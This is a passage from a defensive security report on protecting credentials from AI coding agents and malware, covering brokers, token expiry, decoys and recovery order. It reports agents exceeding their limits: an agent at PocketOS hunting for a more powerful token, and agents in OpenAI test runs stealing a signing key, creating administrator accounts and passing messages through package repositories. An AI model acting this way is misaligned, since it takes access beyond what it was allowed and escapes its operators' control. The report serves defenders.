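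Most of these brokers also can't protect the web shop's database password, because they replace a placeholder in a web request and databases usually have their own way of logging in. *CapSeal* (2026) describes a research prototype that covers SSH as well as web requests, but not ordinary database logins. For the failing test, the simplest solution is still a dummy database with a dummy password.

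When a task is blocked, the developer may paste a full token into the conversation, or the agent may look for another credential, as happened at PocketOS. Teams can reduce both risks by giving developers a quick way to request a new permission and by checking which requests the broker refuses most often.

### Setup effort

The provider of a hosted product handles most of the credential setup. A team that runs its own broker has to list its credentials, decide where each may go and find out how each service expects to receive it. Kenney and colleagues sent the credential for FRED the wrong way in a test of their own product, but the mistake was harmless because the request failed.

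Other mistakes can let the agent run code outside the sandbox. Docker lets the broker fetch a secret by running a command on the host. If that command uses a script in the project folder, the agent can edit the script, and the broker will then run the edited version on the host. Docker therefore tells users to keep such scripts, and any settings they load, out of folders that the sandbox can write to.

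The effort seems most worthwhile for credentials that many agents share, because one broker can protect all of them. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system in which a separate container beside each agent holds its keys. An earlier audit of the same agents had found credentials in startup files, project folders and settings that any user of the machine could read. The container also limits the number, destination and size of the agent's requests, which would make it harder for a hijacked agent to send out a large file.

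A developer with one project may get more from narrowing a token than from setting up a broker. A token for a single repository limits the harm even if a thief copies it. A broker that checks only destinations prevents a thief from copying a full token, but a hijacked agent could still use that token through the broker to damage every repository the developer can change.

### The broker as a target

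A broker collects credentials in one place, which makes it an attractive target. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets that customers had stored for Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, and advised affected customers to replace them. Kenney and colleagues cite this case to show that hosted AI platforms concentrate credentials. The theft of model keys from OpenCode's Console in October 2026 involved the same weakness.

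On a laptop, a broker protects secrets only from programs inside the sandbox. Infisical's broker keeps the real values in its own memory and never writes them to disk, but malware with enough rights on the host could read that memory. Docker normally uses the operating system's keychain, but on Linux machines without one it stores secrets in a file that other programs under the same account can read. Docker's suggested setup for GitHub gets the token from GitHub's command-line tool, and malware that reaches the laptop itself, as the Nx malware did, could get it the same way.

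An intruder who takes over the broker may also be able to hide what they did. In CapSeal's design, the broker grants access, enforces the limits and records each use. This simplifies the rules, because no request can go around the broker. A team using such a design should send the records to a system that the broker can't change.

Running a separate broker for each project would limit what an intruder gains by breaking into one, but it requires more setup. Narrow tokens would also limit the intruder's gains, because a broker's access extends only as far as its credentials allow. The web shop's broker needs only enough access to open pull requests in one repository, so if its token allows only that, a thief who broke into the broker would get no further access.

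Moving an existing token into a broker doesn't remove the copies that agents and tools have already made, so the team should create a new token for the broker and revoke the old one.

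## Limiting how long a stolen credential works

A forgotten or stolen copy of the web shop's old GitHub token keeps working until the token expires or somebody revokes it, so earlier expiry or revocation gives a thief less time to use it.

### The window of use

Let L be the time a credential has left when the thief takes it, D the time its owner needs to detect the theft, and R the time from detection to revocation. The thief's window of use is then

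W = min(L, D + R).

Suppose a thief takes two freshly issued tokens from the developer's laptop. One lasts 90 days and the other an hour.

| When the team revokes both tokens | Window for the 90-day token | Window for the one-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 days | 1 hour |
| Three days after the theft | 3 days | 1 hour |
| Ten minutes after the theft | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

Revoking the tokens after three days shortens the 90-day token's window by 87 days but has no effect on the one-hour token, which expired 71 hours earlier. For a credential with no expiry, such as the shop's database password, the window is D + R, and if nobody notices the theft, the thief can use the credential indefinitely.

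Any estimate of how long a stolen credential works has to include renewals. A thief who also has the refresh token can replace an expired access token, and malware still running on a cloud server can request another credential from the metadata service. A one-hour expiry does little to limit the thief's access until the thief can no longer use the refresh token or reach the metadata service.

### Leaked secrets that nobody replaces

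In practice, D + R is often very long. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found on public GitHub in 2022 and confirmed as working at the time. In January 2025, nearly 70% still worked, and a year later the figure was just over 64%. The chart in GitGuardian's online edition gives the share still valid by year of exposure:

| Year of exposure | Still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
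| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

The small difference between the oldest and newest groups suggests that owners mostly replace a secret soon or not at all. An older study points the same way. Leon, in *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, followed 10,000 secrets leaked on GitHub and found that owners who revoked a key most likely did so within three days. (The title overstates the result, because the study lasted only a month.)

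Verizon's 2025 breach report gives a median of 94 days to fix secrets found in GitHub repositories, according to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). That figure, based on 141 cases, presumably covers only secrets that were eventually fixed. GitGuardian's much worse result probably measures something different. If most leaked secrets still work after four years, the median time to fix all of them must be longer than four years.

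GitGuardian attributes the delay to the risk that replacing a secret will break whatever depends on it. The shop's database password might be in the settings file, the CI system, the live server and an old container image. If the team changes the password and misses a copy that is still in use, the shop goes down, while leaving it unchanged causes no visible problem that day. Long-lived secrets overdue for replacement made up 60% of the policy breaches GitGuardian recorded among customers of its credential-management product.

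Many owners who do respond fix the wrong thing. *Leaked and Still Live*, by Truffle Security, the company behind the TruffleHog scanner, found about 22,000 working secrets on the code-hosting sites GitLab and Bitbucket. Six months after the company reported them to users and service providers, 80.9% still worked.

| What the developer did | Share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.7% |
| Replaced the secret in the current file | 33% |
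| Deleted the repository or made it private | 2.3% |
| Rewrote the repository's history | 0.9% |

These shares add up to almost exactly 100% and include no revoked secrets, so they probably describe only the repositories whose secrets still worked. Even so, over a third of those repositories' developers seem to have noticed the problem but made a change that left the credential valid.

Some of these secrets don't matter because they open test accounts or abandoned projects, but intruders do use old credentials. Google Cloud describes intruders who entered a company in late 2025 with AWS keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 breach at a password-management provider. Even an organisation that specialises in security can fail to detect a leak. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (2026), a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, left dozens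 of the agency's credentials in a public repository for almost six months. They included keys to AWS's cloud for government, and CISA learned of the leak from a journalist.

### Short-lived tokens that malware uses at once

Automatic expiry avoids most of this because it works even if the owner never learns of the theft. The Mini Shai-Hulud wave of May 2026 was a hard test of it. The attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a widely used family of JavaScript tools, without stealing a long-lived npm token.

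TanStack published to npm using identity federation. Its release job could request a signed statement of identity from GitHub, which npm accepted in place of a stored token. The attack needed three conditions: a CI job that ran code from strangers' proposed changes, a build cache shared between that job and the release job, and permission for the release job to request the statement. Malicious code passed through the cache into the release job and stole the short-lived credential there.

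The team's own account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, gives the times on 11 May:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:15:44 | The release job starts |
| 19:20:39 | npm receives the first poisoned versions |
| 19:20:47 | The job ends |
| 19:26:14 | A second job publishes another set |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack |

NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The attackers finished about 24 minutes before anyone raised the alarm.

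A shorter expiry could not have prevented this attack. The token has to last long enough for the release job to publish, and malware inside that job can publish just as quickly. If the token expired after ten seconds, the malware could request another. Expiry helps only if the token's lifetime, L, is shorter than the time between the theft and the harmful use, u, and here u was close to zero.

Such a token therefore needs limits other than a short lifetime. TanStack's release job ran tests and restored cached files while it had permission to publish. A separate publishing job that did neither would have kept the malicious code away from the token. TanStack's team also points out that nobody had to review each release. The legitimate publishing step never ran because the tests had failed, yet npm accepted the packages. A required approval could have stopped them, especially since a request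 to publish after a failed test should look odd to a reviewer. Narrowing the token's scope would also help, since one repository's identity was enough to publish all 42 packages.

Invalidating the token also didn't remove the poisoned versions already published with it. npm doesn't let developers withdraw a package that others depend on, so TanStack's team could only mark most of those versions as unsafe and wait for npm to remove them.

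### The token that Grafana Labs missed

The same attack shows where expiry does work. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, ran the malware on its CI runners at 19:21, within about a minute of the first poisoned release. It detected the activity that day and replaced the credentials it believed the malware had taken, but it missed one, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

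Someone first used the missed credential at 07:21 on 14 May, 60 hours after the theft, and began copying the company's private repositories six hours later. The company's security team learned of a ransom demand on 16 May, confirmed the intrusion at 17:39, and had suspended the known affected credentials by 19:33. D was almost five days and R was about two hours.

If that credential had expired within a day, it would have been useless by the time anyone tried it. Grafana Labs' timeline suggests that the extortionists got it from the people behind the worm, and a stolen credential takes time to change hands. Expiry is good protection against credentials that are passed on this way, and against copies that responders miss. Grafana Labs refused to pay, and has since moved its repositories to a broker that issues narrowly scoped, short-lived tokens.

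### Why an agent's theft looks like a developer's work

Shortening D is difficult when an agent uses the developer's own account. GitHub or AWS receives a valid token, often from the usual machine, and records the developer's name. That record looks the same whether the developer typed the command, the agent ran it as part of its task, or the agent ran it because of a hidden instruction. Hundreds of requests a minute or activity at three in the morning once suggested an intruder, but both are ordinary for an agent.

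The problem is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day and an attacker hijacks one session a month. A detector that catches 99% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones would raise about 300 false alarms for each hijacked session it caught.

The commit history also doesn't reliably show which changes an agent made. According to GitGuardian, some agents commit under their own GitHub identity, while others leave the human as the author and add a line crediting the tool. Anyone can add or omit that line. The TanStack attacker put an invented "claude" identity on the malicious commit, and the August worm later did the same.

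A separate identity that the service itself checks is much more useful. At Grafana Labs, the intruder acted through a bot account. After confirming the intrusion, the company took less than a day to find and reverse every change made by the accounts involved. If the intruder had used a developer's account, someone would have had to separate the malicious changes from the developer's real work. But the bot's first malicious commit went unnoticed for two days, so a separate identity mainly speeds up the investigation. Faster detection also requires alerts for actions the identity should never take.

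### Alerts on new administrators

Creating an administrator is one of the best such actions to watch, as the UNC6426 intrusion showed.

In OpenAI's incident, such an alert was missing or nobody acted on it. On 26 June, an agent with a stolen administrator token created a lasting user account in the package store. OpenAI's responders found the account on 5 July, after the store had crashed. A package store seldom needs new users, so checking an alert for each one would have taken little effort and might have exposed the account nine days earlier.

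An alert shortens only D, and OpenAI's tests kept running for hours after the 19 July alert. For build accounts and agents, it seems worth suspending the new role automatically and letting a person restore it if it is legitimate.

### Planted decoys

A decoy credential, also known as a honeytoken or canary token, looks real but gives no useful access, and it alerts its owner when someone tries it. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on making decoys more convincing, explains that nobody has a legitimate reason to use one, so an alert nearly always means something is wrong. A decoy can still trigger an alert after a thief has copied it to another computer.

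The best evidence for decoys comes from an earlier intrusion at Grafana Labs, in April 2025, when a faulty CI job exposed some of the company's tokens to an outsider. The company had spread thousands of decoys through its code and systems, and one of them alerted the security team at once, according to *Grafana security update* (2025).

The company's timeline for May 2026 lists no decoy alert before the ransom demand. A decoy credential raises an alert only when someone tries it, so an intruder who already has a working credential and only wants to copy repositories can ignore every other key in them. The TanStack malware could also publish without first testing unfamiliar keys.

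Truffle Security tested how quickly outsiders try leaked keys by placing decoy AWS keys in one public repository on each of three sites. In the first hour, the GitHub decoy received 43 attempts and the GitLab decoy received two. Nobody tried the Bitbucket decoy in 48 hours. The numbers are rough because the test used only one repository per site, but outsiders clearly start trying a key soon after it is published on GitHub.

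The absence of an alert from a decoy credential is weaker evidence than an alert, because some scanners recognise common decoys and avoid them. *PHANTOM* gives the example of an AWS key with a default region and a generic user name, which a skilled attacker would distrust. A decoy in the web shop's folder should therefore follow the team's own naming habits.

Decoys may suit agents particularly well. An agent that searches the disk for a more powerful token, as the one at PocketOS did, might try the decoy first. The alert would then show that the agent had exceeded its task, even with no attacker involved. The team has to keep decoys out of files the agent needs, or ordinary work will set them off.

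### Disabling leaked keys automatically

A service can cut both D and R by searching for its own keys in public places and disabling them. Google Cloud disables exposed service account keys by default when it detects them. GitHub scans public commits for token formats that companies have registered with it. Truffle Security found that AWS keys leaked on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked on GitLab and Bitbucket. The sites have different users, which could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

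Truffle Security also built a CI job that finds a GitHub token in a new commit and revokes it. In a demonstration, the token stopped working 12 seconds after the commit. The company estimates that outsiders' scanners take about five minutes to find a secret on GitHub, so the job would normally revoke a token before they found it.

Issuers can find and cancel leaked keys by scanning only when the leak is visible and they can recognise the key. The TanStack malware sent stolen credentials through an encrypted messaging network, where issuers can't scan for them. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, the software company Infinum's account of its response to the attack, says the malware also put stolen data in a public GitHub repository if the victim was an individual developer whose account belonged to no organisation. Scanning could have caught only some of the thefts at best. A database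 password has no outside issuer to cancel it. GitGuardian found that 46% of critical secrets have no automatic test for whether they still work.

### The order of recovery

Recent versions of Shai-Hulud, including the one in the Tensorlake package, made it dangerous to follow the usual advice to revoke a stolen credential immediately, because they installed a program that watched for revocation. In the May wave, according to Infinum, the program deleted the user's home folder when the GitHub token was revoked. In August the attackers could choose the response remotely, so defenders could not tell in advance what revocation would do.

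Recovery should therefore start with the machine:

| Step | For the web shop | What goes wrong if the team leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate the host | Disconnect the laptop from every network | Malware can copy the replacement credentials or retaliate |
| 2. Revoke what it held | Cancel the GitHub token and change the database password | The thief can recreate whatever the team deletes |
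| 3. Revoke what those credentials could create | Remove new roles, keys, accounts and CI jobs | The thief returns without needing the original token |

*Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) explains that isolating the machine is safe because the August program reacted only to a refusal from GitHub, and a disconnected machine receives no reply. Marinho advises against switching the machine off, because its memory may hold evidence. Responders should also copy the malware's files early, since the program deleted itself after 24 hours.

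Marinho would then remove the malware before revoking anything. This is safer if the team may have missed an infected machine, but the credentials stay usable in the meantime. If the team is sure it has isolated every machine that held the token, it can probably revoke the token from a clean computer immediately and rebuild the infected machines before reconnecting them. If a thief is already deleting production data, revoking immediately may well do less harm than waiting, even if it means losing a home folder.

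Developers need to know about this order before they act on instinct. Infinum first messaged all its engineers, asking them not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious programs. It then used its device-management software to search every computer for traces of the malware. It found none, so its plan for isolating machines went untested. Automatic revocation carries the same risk, because it can happen before anyone disconnects the laptop.

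In the second step, issuing a new key isn't enough if the old one still works. Compiling a complete list of the credentials to replace is also hard. Grafana Labs quickly replaced a large number of tokens in May, but the intruder got in with one it had missed. After the ransom demand, the company suspended all its GitHub applications and replaced every credential the intruder might have reached. This was disruptive, but it didn't depend on knowing exactly what the malware had read.

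The third step follows from the reachability graph. If C is the set of credentials a thief has taken or created, the thief has access until the last one stops working, so the total window is the largest W of any credential in C. A thief who uses a one-hour credential to create a permanent administrator role has an unlimited window unless somebody finds and removes the role.

### The signing key left behind at OpenAI

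A stolen signing key is the most serious case, because its holder can create valid tokens without requesting them from the service. On 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in the rebuilt package store and took the key that the store used to sign administrator tokens. They left the key material, and code for making tokens with it, in parts of the store's cache that anyone could read without logging in.

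Six days later, agents running on a different model in a separate test run found these files. They used the key to make a new administrator token, which the store accepted, so they didn't have to repeat the original break-in. OpenAI notes that they didn't have to keep a hidden program on the store either, since they could make a new token whenever they wanted.

Short expiry on administrator tokens would not have helped, because the attacker could make a new token whenever one expired. Revoking the tokens one at a time would have failed for the same reason, so the store had to stop trusting the key used to make them. Deleting the files from the cache would not have been enough either, because a copy of the key had also reached an outside site.

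In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, shut down six groups of containers and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI also reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster. If responders had only removed the 22 accounts, anyone with the signing key could have created another. A team should therefore begin the third step with credentials that can create others, such as signing keys and roles that can make new roles, and then delete the accounts that came from them.
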